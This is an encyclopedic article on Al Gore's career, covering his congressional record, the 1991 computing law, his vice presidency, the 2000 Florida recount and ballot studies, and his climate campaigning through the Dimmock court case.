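# Al Gore's career: Congress, the vice presidency, climate campaigning and technology

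## Education, journalism and the record in Congress, 1965–1992

Albert Arnold "Al" Gore Jr. (born March 31, 1948) is an American politician, investor and climate campaigner. He represented Tennessee in Congress for 16 years, served two terms as vice president under Bill Clinton, and lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush after a dispute over the vote count in Florida. Since then he has worked mainly on climate change, and has held positions at Apple and Google. His father, Albert Gore Sr., was also a Tennessee congressman and senator, and sponsored legislation that led to the interstate highway system. The younger Gore later used those highways as a model for a national computer network.

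The main dates are these:

- **1965–69:** studies government at Harvard.
- **1969–71:** serves in the US Army, the last months of it in Vietnam.
- **1971–76:** reports for *The Tennessean* in Nashville and attends Vanderbilt University.
- **1977–85:** sits in the House of Representatives.
- **1985–93:** sits in the Senate, and runs for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1988.
- **1993–2001:** serves as vice president.
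- **2000:** wins the popular vote for president but loses the electoral vote.
- **2001:** becomes an adviser to Google.
- **2003–24:** sits on Apple's board.
- **2004:** co-founds the firm Generation Investment Management.
- **2006–07:** presents the climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* and shares the Nobel Peace Prize.
- **2020:** co-founds Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from satellite and other data with the help of AI.

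### Harvard, the Army and The Tennessean

Gore arrived at Harvard planning to study English and write novels, but switched to government. His senior thesis, "The Impact of Television on the Conduct of the Presidency, 1947–1969", earned an A. He kept up his interest in television after he entered Congress. In March 1979 he became the first member to speak on television from the House chamber, and as a senator he pressed the Senate to allow cameras too, which it did in 1986. His interest in global warming also began at Harvard, in a class he took in his last year with Roger Revelle, an oceanographer who had studied what happens to the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

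Gore opposed the Vietnam War but enlisted in August 1969. He was one of only about a dozen of the 1,115 men in his Harvard class who went to Vietnam. The U.S. Senate's official biography, *Albert A. Gore, Jr., 45th Vice President (1993-2001)*, gives two reasons for his enlistment. His draft board in Carthage, Tennessee, was small, so if he stayed out, someone else from the town would have to go. His father, a prominent critic of the war, also faced a hard re-election campaign in 1970, and Gore thought he could best help the antiwar cause by helping him win. Gore reached Vietnam on January 2, 1971, after his father had lost, and wrote for *The Castle Courier*, a newspaper for army engineers. The biography puts his time there at six months, but he left the Army in May, so less than five seems more accurate.

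Back in Tennessee, Gore started two degrees at Vanderbilt and finished neither. *GORE, Albert Arnold, Jr. (1948-)*, an entry in Voteview's database of congressional votes, places him at the divinity school in 1971–72 and the law school in 1974–76. Meanwhile, he took a night-shift job at *The Tennessean* and proved good at investigations. His reporting on corruption in Nashville's Metro Council led to the arrest and prosecution of two councilmen in separate cases. Gore said he moved from journalism to law because a reporter could expose corruption but could not change it. In early 1976 he heard that the local congressman was retiring, and within hours he decided to quit law school and run for the seat.

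### The House and the Senate

At 28, Gore won a nine-candidate Democratic primary with 32 percent of the vote, three points ahead of the runner-up, and faced no Republican in November. He presented himself as a moderate and mostly voted as one. He opposed federal funding of abortion and voted against a ban on interstate handgun sales, but he also voted for the Martin Luther King holiday and, as a senator in 1988, to override President Reagan's veto of a civil rights bill.

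As a freshman in a majority of 292, Gore had little hope of shaping major legislation. He could also gain influence through oversight hearings, in which a committee questions officials and companies about their work, and he chaired the House Science Committee's investigations subcommittee for four years. The U.S. Senate biography compares this work to his old reporting, but with subpoena power. He sponsored legislation to create the Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and to toughen the warnings on cigarette packs. Tougher warnings were a risky cause for him because he came from a tobacco state and his family had grown the crop.

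Gore's interest in arms control came from his constituents. At a meeting of high-school girls in Murfreesboro, he asked how many expected a nuclear war in their lifetime, and most of them raised their hands. In the spring of 1982, after more than a year of study on the House Intelligence Committee, he published what became known as the Gore Plan. It addressed missiles that carry several warheads. Such a missile is useful in a first strike because it can hit several enemy silos, and it is a tempting target because one incoming warhead can destroy all the warheads it carries. Gore proposed reducing the number of these missiles and deploying mobile launchers with a single warhead, which are harder to find and less worth attacking. The Reagan administration took up some of these ideas in its negotiations with the Soviet Union.

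Gore began holding hearings on the greenhouse effect in 1981. They were not the first congressional hearings on climate change, though profiles of him often describe them that way. Revelle had told House appropriators in 1956 and 1957 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might warm the planet, although those were budget hearings for a wider research program. A House science subcommittee held several days of hearings on a national climate program in May 1976, before Gore had held elected office, and the Senate energy committee held one specifically on the build-up of carbon dioxide in April 1980. Gore has a stronger claim to credit for starting early and returning to the subject when few others in Congress did.

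Gore's environmental bills mostly failed. Congress did not enact his 1989 bill to protect Antarctica or a 1992 proposal to stabilize carbon dioxide emissions. The issue did not help him as a presidential candidate either. He entered the 1988 race at 39, in his first Senate term, and at first talked about the environment and digital technology. After the columnist George Will dismissed the environmental part as "not even peripheral", Gore dropped it and ran as a "raging moderate" and a supporter of strong defense. On Super Tuesday, when most of the South voted, he carried six states, against seven for Michael Dukakis and five for Jesse Jackson. But he had skipped the earlier contests and looked like a regional candidate. In New York he accepted the endorsement of Mayor Ed Koch, whose attacks on Jackson overshadowed Gore. He finished with 10 percent of the vote there, which ended his campaign.

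Gore later wondered why the criticism had made him doubt his own judgment, and he returned to environmental issues. In 1990 he presided over a conference where legislators from more than 40 countries discussed a "Global Marshall Plan", under which rich nations would help poorer ones grow without damaging the environment. He chose not to run for president in 1992, citing his family, and finished *Earth in the Balance* instead. In it, he argues that complacency had allowed environmental conditions to deteriorate worldwide, and that the remedy was to change "the foundation of our civilization". It was the first book by a sitting senator to become a *New York Times* best-seller since John F. Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage*.

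Gore broke with most of his party in January 1991, when he was one of ten Democrats who voted to authorize the use of force against Iraq. The Senate approved the measure by 52 votes to 47. His vote was consistent with what he had said about defense in 1988. Within two months he was also using the war to argue for another project, telling a Senate hearing that American missiles had performed well because of federal computer research in the 1970s.

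### The computing laws

That project had begun five years earlier. In the mid-1980s the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) was paying for five supercomputer centers and planning a network, NSFNET, so that scientists elsewhere could use them. In 1986 Gore and the Republican senator Slade Gorton introduced the Supercomputer Network Study Act. It called for a two-year study of what research computers would need from communications networks over the next 15 years, including transmission speed, security, compatible software and optical fiber. The proposal became an amendment to the NSF's authorization bill, alongside a second Gore amendment about the greenhouse effect. Gore told the Senate that the country would need "a telecommunications highway connecting users coast to coast".

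In 1988 a group led by Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist at UCLA, gave Congress the report *Toward a National Research Network*. Kleinrock had helped build the ARPANET, the Defense Department network from which the Internet grew. Gore began drafting a bill after hearing the report and introduced it that October. The bill, listed as S. 2918 in the Government Printing Office's index, made no progress in the few weeks left of that Congress.

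Gore tried again the next year with the *National High-Performance Computer Technology Act* (1989), which proposed a network carrying three gigabits (three billion bits) per second by 1996, a digital library, and $1.75 billion in funding over five years. He argued that the market would not build the network unaided, just as it had not built the interstates, and that the government's share would cost less than one Stealth bomber. The bill would have phased out the public network once commercial networks could meet researchers' needs.

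There was a standing joke that Gore had tried to explain artificial intelligence to sleepy colleagues in the House, but his most definite statements about AI at the time come from his speeches for the computing bills, not from hearings. In 1988 he listed AI programs among the things his bill would develop. In 1989 he promised to emphasize "artificial intelligence projects like neural networks", and the bill made stimulating AI research one of its formal purposes. Gore treated AI as one more technology in which the United States had to keep ahead of Japan and Europe. The speech doesn't mention robotics or risks from AI.

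A revised version passed the Senate unanimously in October 1990, but the House adjourned without acting on it. Gore introduced the third attempt at the bill at a hearing on March 5, 1991, and welcomed the new support of President George H. W. Bush, who had put $149 million of new money for these technologies into his budget (*Statement of Senator Al Gore*, 1991). Both houses agreed on a text in November, and Bush signed it on December 9.

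The U.S. Congress' *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991* (1991) directed federal agencies to support a National Research and Education Network linking universities, government and industry in every state. Parts of it were to reach one gigabit per second by 1996, "to the extent technically feasible". That was a third of the speed in Gore's earlier bill, but about 670 times what NSFNET then carried. The Act also required the president to run a coordinated program of computing research across the agencies, and his science office to report on it every year. It does not mention AI, and it replaced research on artificial intelligence, one of the purposes listed in the 1989 bill, with research on "software technology".

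The sums look large. Added up over fiscal years 1992 to 1996 they come to about $2.9 billion:

| Agency | Five-year authorization |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $1,547 million |
| Department of Energy | $667 million |
| NASA | $609 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $30 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $25 million |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $17.5 million |
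| Department of Education | $9.5 million |

But an authorization only permits spending; Congress still has to appropriate the money each year. For every agency except the Department of Energy, the amounts were to come "from sums otherwise authorized", meaning from the budget the agency already had. The Act therefore authorized at most $667 million in new spending. It assigned duties to the Defense Department's research agency, which had created the ARPANET, but specified no sum for it.

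According to a Clinton White House page from Gore's vice presidency, the program the law authorized was distributing more than $1 billion a year among ten agencies and had paid for Mosaic, the first widely used graphical web browser. Programmers at the NSF-funded supercomputer center in Illinois released Mosaic in 1993, and within a year more than a million copies were in use. These results are impressive, but the White House had every reason to credit Gore with them, and some of the money would probably have been spent without him. In his signing remarks (George Bush Presidential Library, 1991), Bush described the Act as carrying out his own budget initiative, thanked a long list of his officials and did not mention Gore. Gore himself had called the administration's program "very similar" to his bill.

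The order of events favors Gore, whose first bill came more than two years before Bush's budget. But that bill drew on a 1987 report from the White House science office, so the ideas went back and forth between the two branches. I think Gore turned a plan that officials and scientists already liked into a law that outlasted the administration.

Today's federal coordination of computing research grew out of Gore's bill. Early in 1992 the Act gave rise to the High Performance Computing and Communications Program, whose legal name since 2017 has been the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program. NITRD's official history traces the program to the 1991 Act, which is still law and was amended as recently as December 2022. Federal coordination of AI research grew only partly out of the bill. NITRD set up a working group on AI research in 2018, but Congress gave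 the field a separate statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in 2020. The research network at the center of the bill did not last as a separate project. According to NITRD, Congress had recognized by 1998 that the Internet had overtaken the network, and redirected the research accordingly.

### The remark about the Internet

On March 9, 1999, Wolf Blitzer of CNN asked Gore, then preparing to run for president, why Democrats should choose him over Bill Bradley. In a rambling answer, Gore said, "During my service in the United States Congress ..." He then claimed initiative on economic growth, the environment and education, and Blitzer did not challenge him.

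Other commentators criticized or mocked Gore's remark about creating the internet. In *Reason*'s *Source Code* (1999), Virginia Postrel called it "a gaffe worthy of Dan Quayle". The trade publication Tech Monitor pointed out that Gore was 21, and eight years away from Congress, when the ARPANET began in 1969. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, joked that he had invented the paper clip. "Creating" soon became "inventing", a word Gore had not used but which already appeared in the headline material of Postrel's column. The fact-checking site Snopes blames critics and pundits for altering the wording and dropping the context.

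Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf, the two engineers with the best claim to having invented the Internet, defended Gore in September 2000, weeks before the presidential election. They had designed TCP/IP, the protocols by which computers on the Internet exchange data. In *Al Gore and the Internet*, they wrote that no one person had invented the Internet and that they did not believe Gore had meant to claim he had. They called him the first political leader to recognize its importance and said that, to their knowledge, no other elected official had contributed more over a longer period. They were not quite disinterested, since the timing was political and Cerf sat on an advisory committee to the Clinton administration, but they knew the history first-hand.

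Kahn and Cerf began their work in 1973, the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on January 1, 1983, and the NSF chose the same protocols for NSFNET in 1985. Gore's first bill on computer networks came in 1986, so "creating" was the wrong verb. Kahn and Cerf date his advocacy to the 1970s, and Gore said much the same in 1991, but there is no network bill from those earlier years to support these accounts. The bills of 1986 to 1991 do support the claim that Gore led the effort in Congress to expand and fund a national research network, when very few of his colleagues were interested in one.

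## The vice presidency and the 2000 election: reports, rulings and ballot counts

Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in July 1992. Both men were Southerners in their forties, whereas presidential candidates usually pick someone who balances the ticket. They won that November and again in 1996. The Constitution gives a vice president little to do beyond presiding over the Senate and breaking its ties, so any further influence depends on the president. Clinton and Gore agreed to have a private lunch every week. They also agreed that Gore would have a say in senior appointments and take the lead on the environment, technology and reform of the bureaucracy. Walter Mondale had also lunched weekly with Jimmy Carter, but he avoided running programs of his own, while Gore sought them out.

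The arrangement had visible effects. Carol Browner, a former Gore aide, ran the Environmental Protection Agency for all eight years, and Gore led a standing commission with the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. In August 1993 his tie-breaking vote carried Clinton's first budget through the Senate. But nobody kept minutes of the lunches, so Gore is easier to judge by the projects he ran or promoted in public.

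### Reinventing government

In March 1993 Clinton announced a six-month review of the federal government and put Gore in charge. The National Performance Review published 384 recommendations that September, aiming for a government that "works better and costs less". They included government-wide changes, such as a smaller workforce, simpler purchasing and more use of information technology, and changes to single agencies, such as ending the Agriculture Department's subsidy for wool and mohair. Gore promoted the report on David Letterman's television show by smashing an ashtray with a hammer, to mock the specifications for how a government ashtray should break. In December 1994 he began a second round to look for functions the government could drop or privatize.

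The Review, which later renamed itself, put its total savings at $136.6 billion in the National Partnership for Reinventing Government's *Savings Associated With NPR* (1999). The breakdown, in slightly rounded figures, was as follows:

| Source of claimed savings | Amount |
|---|---|
| Smaller federal workforce | $54.8 billion |
| Purchasing and information technology | $12.7 billion |
| Changes at individual agencies, first round | $14.7 billion |
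| Changes at individual agencies, second round | $29.6 billion |
| Savings beyond the Review's own recommendations | $24.9 billion |

About $23 billion of the last item came from auctions of wireless licenses, which raised money for the Treasury but had little to do with running agencies more cheaply. The Review also fell short of its own forecasts. It had expected $108 billion from the first round and $69.4 billion from the second, but by September 1997 it counted $82.2 billion and $29.6 billion as secured.

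The job cuts are the best-supported part of the record. A 1994 law required the government to shed 272,900 civilian positions by the end of fiscal 1999, and the administration reported a cut of 365,000 a year before the deadline. The Review estimated the savings by multiplying the number of positions by the average cost of a federal employee. This ignored severance pay and extra pension costs, though the Congressional Budget Office's 1996 estimate, which used a different method, was several billion dollars higher. It is less clear how many of the jobs would have gone anyway, since many were civilian posts at the Defense Department, which was shrinking after the Cold War.

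*NPR's Savings* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined six recommendations at three agencies. These accounted for $29.6 billion, or 22 percent, of the total savings claimed. The White House budget office had produced the estimates, and it had credited Gore's review with nearly all the changes in the budgets involved. For reinventing NASA, it counted the whole expected fall in the agency's budget over five years, $8.5 billion, although Congress had capped spending and NASA's administrator had started cutting before the review existed. For redirecting the Energy Department's laboratories, it counted $7 billion of reductions in nuclear weapons work, which the review had only advised the department to "continue".

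GAO also found double counting of $770 million at the Agriculture Department and up to $1.4 billion at NASA. The budget office had no documentation for four of the six estimates, which totaled $21.8 billion. Some of the errors worked against Gore, since the two documented estimates were too low by a combined $1.9 billion. The wool and mohair claim of $702 million was straightforward because the government had stopped paying a subsidy.

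The auditors did not calculate the true savings, and they warned against applying their findings to recommendations they had not examined. GAO had already reported in 1996 that it could not obtain the original data behind the second-round estimates. GAO's *Reinventing Government*, published in 2000, examined 72 recommendations at ten agencies. The agencies considered 33 of them fully implemented and 30 partly implemented. That is a good rate for a government commission, even allowing for the agencies rating themselves. Gore's review probably changed how agencies bought things and organized their work, but the $137 billion figure is not a reliable measure of its results.

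### The information superhighway

In Congress, Gore had promoted a research network that was to be largely a public project. As vice president, he planned for private companies to build and own the information superhighway, a high-speed network open to homes, schools and businesses. The administration published its agenda for the network, officially called the "National Information Infrastructure", in September 1993. The government would encourage competition, pay for research and try to include poor and rural areas. Gore pointed out that 22 percent of white primary-school pupils had a computer at home, compared with less than 7 percent of African American children, and in January 1994 he called for a connection to every classroom by 2000.

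Much of the agenda needed legislation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the first major revision of communications law since 1934, let telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets and required local telephone monopolies to open their networks to competitors. Gore had lobbied for it, but a Republican Congress wrote and passed it by large majorities, so they share the credit and the blame. Competition in local telephone service developed slowly, and several of the regional companies merged instead.

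The Act also entitled schools and libraries to discounts, under a provision sponsored by senators of both parties. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission turned this into the E-Rate program, which offered discounts of 20 to 90 percent, with the largest going to the poorest schools. The program could spend up to $2.25 billion a year. Telephone companies paid for it and passed the cost on to their customers, which is why opponents called it the "Gore tax".

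In 1994, 3 percent of public-school classrooms had Internet access. By 2000, 77 percent did, which was still short of Gore's target. The E-Rate does not account for all of the increase, because the share had already reached 27 percent in 1997, before the program had paid for anything. That earlier growth was partly due to volunteers who wired schools on "NetDays" that Clinton and Gore publicized.

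Gore's technology policy had one clear failure, the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys so that police with legal authority could still listen in. The National Security Agency had begun the work before Clinton took office, but Gore defended the chip in 1994. Civil liberties groups and leading cryptographers objected, few customers wanted it, and the administration had abandoned it by 1996.

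### Kyoto and the fundraising controversy

In December 1997 delegates from more than 150 countries met in Kyoto to agree on binding limits for the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. The United States had offered to return to its 1990 level by 2008–2012, while the European Union wanted much deeper cuts. Gore arrived on December 8, with the talks near deadlock, and announced that he was telling the American delegation to show "increased negotiating flexibility". Three days later the United States accepted a target 7 percent below its 1990 level. Gore was in Kyoto for less than a day and professional negotiators did most of the bargaining, but his instruction allowed them to make concessions.

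The Kyoto Protocol faced opposition in the Senate, which had voted 95–0 in July 1997 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto set no limits for China or India. Ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Gore said after the conference that the administration would not submit the treaty until key developing countries took part. The United States signed it in November 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and his successor rejected it in 2001. The 95–0 vote took place more than four months before the treaty was adopted, though people sometimes describe it as the Senate's rejection of Kyoto.

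Gore's part in raising money for the 1996 campaign did him more immediate damage. He had made fundraising calls from the White House and attended an event at a Buddhist temple in California that produced illegal donations. He defended the calls by saying there was "no controlling legal authority" against them, and the phrase became a joke. Attorney General Janet Reno repeatedly declined to seek an outside prosecutor, and Gore faced no charges, though a jury convicted the fundraiser Maria Hsia over the temple donations.

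### The 2000 vote and the Florida margin

Gore won the Democratic nomination in 2000 without losing a primary and chose Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut as his running mate. On November 7 he received 50,999,897 votes to 50,456,002 for George W. Bush, the governor of Texas, a lead of 543,895. Bush won the electoral vote 271 to 266, with 270 needed to win. One Gore elector, from Washington, DC, left her ballot blank. Gore lost Tennessee, whose 11 electoral votes would have made him president even without Florida.

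Florida had 25. On election night the television networks gave the state to Gore, withdrew that, gave it to Bush and withdrew that as well. Gore telephoned Bush to concede and then called back to retract it. Bush's lead in the state changed as follows:

| Stage | Bush's lead |
|---|---|
| First count, November 8 | 1,784 |
| After the automatic machine recount | 327 |
| County returns of November 14 | 300 |
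| After overseas absentee ballots, November 18 | 930 |
| Certification, November 26 | 537 |

Each of these numbers is less reliable than it looks. In the "machine recount", eighteen counties with about a quarter of the state's votes never ran their ballots through the machines again. Imai and King point out in *Did Illegal Overseas Absentee Ballots Decide the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?* that Gore was 202 votes ahead among votes cast by election day. Bush then gained 739 votes from overseas ballots, enough to put him ahead. Journalists later found that officials had accepted 680 flawed overseas ballots, but Imai and King concluded that throwing them out would probably have narrowed Bush's lead without reversing it.

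### Bush v. Gore

Gore asked for hand recounts in four Democratic-leaning counties: Volusia, Palm Beach, Broward and Miami-Dade. Florida law required candidates to request recounts county by county. Gore also proposed a statewide hand recount but did not formally request one, and Bush declined the proposal. Katherine Harris, the Republican secretary of state, held to a November 14 deadline that most of the four counties could not meet. The Florida Supreme Court extended the deadline to November 26. Harris certified Bush's victory that evening, although the recounts in Palm Beach and Miami-Dade were unfinished, and Gore went to court to contest the result.

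On December 8 the Florida Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in Gore's favor. It ordered a hand count of about 9,000 Miami-Dade undervotes and of the undervotes in every other county that had not yet counted them by hand. Undervotes were ballots on which the machine had read no choice for president. A ballot would count if it gave a "clear indication of the intent of the voter". The court also added 383 votes that Gore had gained in the partial recounts, which cut Bush's lead to 154. Counting began the next morning, but the US Supreme Court stopped it that afternoon by a 5–4 vote.

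The Court ruled on the night of December 12. According to its unsigned opinion, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), the recount violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because Florida had no specific rules for judging a voter's intent. Palm Beach had changed its standard several times during its count. Broward had used a looser standard than Palm Beach and found almost three times as many new votes. The order also left out overvotes, ballots on which the machine had read more than one choice, so only voters who had marked too little got a second chance. The justices limited their reasoning "to the present circumstances".

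The vote in Bush v. Gore is often given as 7–2 and sometimes as 5–4. Seven justices saw constitutional problems that needed a remedy, but two of them, David Souter and Stephen Breyer, dissented because they wanted Florida to have the chance to adopt a uniform standard and finish counting by December 18, when the electors were to meet. The other five held that time had already run out, and that 5–4 decision ended the recount. SCOTUSblog also counts the equal protection ruling as 5–4, which is reasonable because only five justices joined the opinion.

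The most disputed part of the ruling is its argument about time. December 12 was an optional deadline. A state that settled its disputes by then could be sure that Congress would accept its electors, and the majority relied on the Florida court's view that the state's legislature wanted that protection. Critics object that the Court halted the count on December 9 and then ruled three days later that it was too late to continue. But a lawful count would have required new standards, new procedures and judicial review of disputed ballots, and six more days might well not have been enough. The ruling settled who would be president, but the Court made no finding about which candidate more Floridians had voted for.

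Gore conceded on December 13, saying that he disagreed with the decision but accepted it. On January 6, 2001, he presided over the electoral vote count as president of the Senate. House Democrats objected to Florida's votes, but Gore overruled them because they lacked the required support of a senator.

### The uncounted ballots

The ballots were public records under Florida law, so outsiders could inspect them. Eight news organizations, including the Associated Press, CNN and *The New York Times*, hired NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to examine the undervotes and overvotes from all 67 counties in 2001. Reviewers recorded what they saw on each ballot without deciding whether it was a vote. Three people independently examined each undervote, and a computer later applied the different counting rules. The newspapers wanted to know who had won, but NORC's *2000 Florida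 Ballots Project* (2015) describes the goal as testing the reliability of the voting systems, not declaring a winner.

Dan Keating of *The Washington Post* helped to run the project. Keating (2002), in *Democracy Counts*, gives these results for the 174,500 ballots, where a "chad" is the piece of card that a voter punches out and a "dimple" is a dent in one that stayed attached:

| What was counted | Winner | Margin |
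|---|---|---|
| All ballots statewide, by each county's own standard | Gore | 171 |
| All ballots, fully punched chads and limited marks on paper ballots | Gore | 115 |
| All ballots, any dimple or mark | Gore | 107 |
| All ballots, chads with one corner detached or any mark on paper | Gore | 60 |
| All ballots in the four counties Gore chose | Bush | 225 |
| Undervotes statewide, as the Florida court ordered | Bush | 430 |
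| The court's recount as counties were carrying it out | Bush | 493 |
| Certified result | Bush | 537 |

The long argument over whether to count dimpled ballots turned out not to matter much. Gore would have won under every standard if officials had counted all the ballots, and lost if they had counted only some of them. Under the loosest standard, Bush gained a net 300 votes from the undervotes and Gore gained a net 885 from the overvotes.

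Most overvotes can't be recovered in a recount because no one can tell which candidate the voter wanted. Only 1 percent of those on the most common type of punch card were recoverable, compared with 12 percent of those on paper ballots read by optical scanners. On the recoverable paper ballots, the voter had typically filled in the oval beside a candidate and then written the same name in the write-in space. The machine rejected the ballot for having two marks, although the voter's choice was obvious and Florida law allowed it. Only some counties checked for such ballots on election night.

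Gore's lawyers sought to count punch-card undervotes, which would have helped Bush, while Bush's lawyers told the Supreme Court that it was unfair to leave out the overvotes, which would have elected Gore. Terry Lewis, the judge in charge of the statewide recount, later said he had been considering whether to include overvotes. Some Democrats conclude that Gore would have won if the Court had let the count continue. Keating doubts this, because the parties had litigated every other step and would surely have litigated that one.

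The review is the best evidence of what was on the ballots, but it can't support a precise margin. The three reviewers disagreed about 8,122 of the roughly 24,000 ballots on which at least one of them saw a vote for Bush or Gore under the dimple standard. Keating's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the net gains of 300 and 885 imply a Gore lead of 48 under the loosest standard, not 107. Real recount teams, watched by party observers, would have made their own mistakes. It seems that a complete count would more likely than not have favored Gore, and that the recount under way would probably have confirmed Bush's win.

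### The butterfly ballot

A recount could not correct votes marked for the wrong candidate, and thousands of voters in Palm Beach County complained that the ballot had led them to make that mistake. The election supervisor, a Democrat, had wanted larger type for elderly voters, so the ballot listed the candidates on two facing pages with one column of holes between them. Bush was first on the left-hand page and had the first hole. Gore was second on that page but had the third hole, because the second belonged to Pat Buchanan, the Reform Party candidate, at the top of the right-hand page. Buchanan received 3,407 votes in the county, a liberal one that his campaign had not visited.

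Wand, Shotts and colleagues tested the explanation in *The Butterfly Did It*. They predicted Buchanan's vote in 3,053 US counties from earlier elections and demographic data, using a method that keeps a few extreme counties from distorting the prediction. Palm Beach County's excess over its predicted vote was the most abnormal in the country. They then compared election-day ballots with absentee ballots, which did not have the butterfly layout. Buchanan won 0.85 percent of the county's election-day votes and 0.22 percent of its absentee votes. At the absentee rate, he would have received 854 election-day votes instead of 3,310. No other Florida county showed a significant difference between the two kinds of ballot.

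Wand and colleagues then examined who had cast these votes. Buchanan did better in precincts where the Democratic candidate for the Senate, Bill Nelson, did better, while other Reform candidates did worse there. Records of individual ballots showed that about 10 in every 1,000 of Nelson's election-day voters also voted for Buchanan, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 of his absentee voters, a difference of about 2,300 people. Since 90 percent of Nelson's absentee voters chose Gore, the researchers concluded that Gore lost at least 2,000 votes because of the layout, nearly four times Bush's certified margin.

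The researchers had served as unpaid expert witnesses for voters who sued over the ballot, and absentee voters are not a random sample of the electorate. But anyone who rejects the result would have to explain why Buchanan appealed to Democrats in one county, and only on election day, when no other Reform candidate did. The study estimates the number of mistaken votes without identifying individual ones. Inspecting the ballots could not reveal that number, because a mistaken vote for Buchanan looks exactly like a sincere one.

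The layout also produced spoiled ballots. Keating counted 8,170 ballots punched for both Gore and one of the candidates next to him, and 1,668 punched for both Bush and Buchanan. In Duval County, which spread the candidates over two pages and told people to vote on every page, Gore lost a net 2,585 votes to similar errors. Across the state, overvotes were more than five times as common in heavily African American precincts as in heavily white ones. They were rarest where a scanner at the polling place warned voters of an error and let them try again.

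In *The Wrong Man is President!* (2004), Walter Mebane, who co-wrote the butterfly study, estimated the result if the whole state had used those scanners. He treated overvoters as a mixture of people with a real preference and people marking at random. To separate them, he compared their Senate votes with those of people who had marked only one presidential candidate. The closer the match, the more of the overvotes he counted as intended. He concluded that Gore would have won Florida by more than 30,000 votes. The exact figure depends on the model, but only a large error in the model would change the winner.

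The Florida Supreme Court held that the butterfly ballot was lawful and dismissed the voters' suits without hearing evidence on how many people the ballot had misled, so it gave Gore no legal claim to the state's electoral votes.

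## Climate campaigning since 2001: the film, the Nobel Prize and Climate Reality

After leaving office in January 2001, Gore returned to a talk on global warming that he had first given with flip charts in 1989. He turned it into a computer slide show and, by his own estimate, had presented it more than a thousand times by 2006. The producer Laurie David saw a ten-minute version at a public meeting in New York in 2004 and proposed a film, to which Gore agreed after some persuasion. The director, Davis Guggenheim, mostly filmed the talk in front of a small audience in Los Angeles. He added episodes from Gore's life because he thought a filmed lecture would not hold viewers' attention without a character to follow.

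*An Inconvenient Truth* opened in May 2006, cost about $1.5 million and earned almost $50 million worldwide. It won two Academy Awards, best documentary for Guggenheim and best song for Melissa Etheridge, but Gore himself did not receive one. A sequel, *An Inconvenient Sequel: Truth to Power*, came out in 2017 and followed Gore to the Paris climate talks of 2015. It earned $5.4 million, about a ninth as much as the original.

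In October 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The committee honored both for spreading knowledge about man-made climate change and laying the foundations for measures against it. It called Gore probably "the single individual who has done most" to create worldwide understanding of those measures. According to Melville-Brown's *Pupils and partisan political propaganda*, the committee justified awarding a peace prize by arguing that a changing climate increases the danger of violent conflict. The prize recognized Gore as a communicator, so it is weak evidence that the film got the science right.

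### The science and the Dimmock case

Scientists mostly thought *An Inconvenient Truth* was accurate. In 2006 the Associated Press contacted more than 100 climate researchers, and all 19 who had seen the film or read the accompanying book said that Gore had conveyed the science accurately, with few errors. Those who had chosen to see it may already have been sympathetic, but some of them also pointed out mistakes. Eric Steig, who studies ice cores, praised the film but disputed Gore's statement that the effect of the US Clean Air Act is visible in Antarctic ice; the effect appears in ice from Greenland instead.

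The film's most detailed public test came in an English court. In 2007 the government sent the film to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a truck driver and school governor with two sons at state schools, asked the High Court to declare this unlawful. English law forbids schools to promote "partisan political views" and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way.

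In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, the judge (Burton, 2007) accepted the film's four main scientific claims: the planet is warming, human emissions are the main cause, unchecked warming will do serious harm, and people can do something about it. He agreed with the government's expert that Gore's account was "broadly accurate". He also identified nine "errors", a word he kept in quotation marks, and explained that the hearing was not an analysis of the scientific questions. He assessed the film mainly against the IPCC's 2007 report, which appeared after the film.

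The climate scientists Schmidt and Mann (2007), in *Convenient Untruths*, answered him point by point:

| Subject | The judge's objection | Schmidt and Mann's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | A 20-foot rise from melting ice sheets would take millennia | Gore gave no date, and seas stood about that high 125,000 years ago |
| Pacific islands | There is no evidence that islanders "all had to evacuate to New Zealand" | Possibly "one unwise choice of tense" |
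| Atlantic currents | The IPCC considers a shutdown very unlikely | A slowdown is likely, and few scientists rule out a larger change |
| Ice cores | The graphs of carbon dioxide and temperature do not prove what Gore asserts | Gore called the relationship complex, and his main point is right |
| Kilimanjaro | Scientists cannot attribute the loss of snow mainly to human-caused warming | Gore did not blame warming alone, and most tropical glaciers are shrinking |
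| Lake Chad | Population growth, overgrazing and regional climate are likelier causes | Falling rainfall is the main cause, and humans probably caused part of it |
| Hurricane Katrina | There is not enough evidence to blame warming | Gore never said that warming caused Katrina |
| Polar bears | The only study before the court described four bears that drowned in a storm | Gore accurately reported unusual drownings in 2004 |
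| Coral reefs | It is hard to separate warming from overfishing and pollution | Gore mentioned "other factors" too |

Schmidt and Mann, who had already reviewed the film favorably, are too generous about the islands, because Gore described an evacuation that had not happened. The ice-core objection is also partly valid. The most likely explanation is that changes in the Earth's orbit started the warming, which released carbon dioxide from the oceans, which then caused more warming. Gore left out the first two steps. The judge's objections about sea level and Katrina concern the impression the pictures leave, since Gore's words don't go as far. They are reasonable worries about a film for schoolchildren, but they don't show that Gore said anything false.

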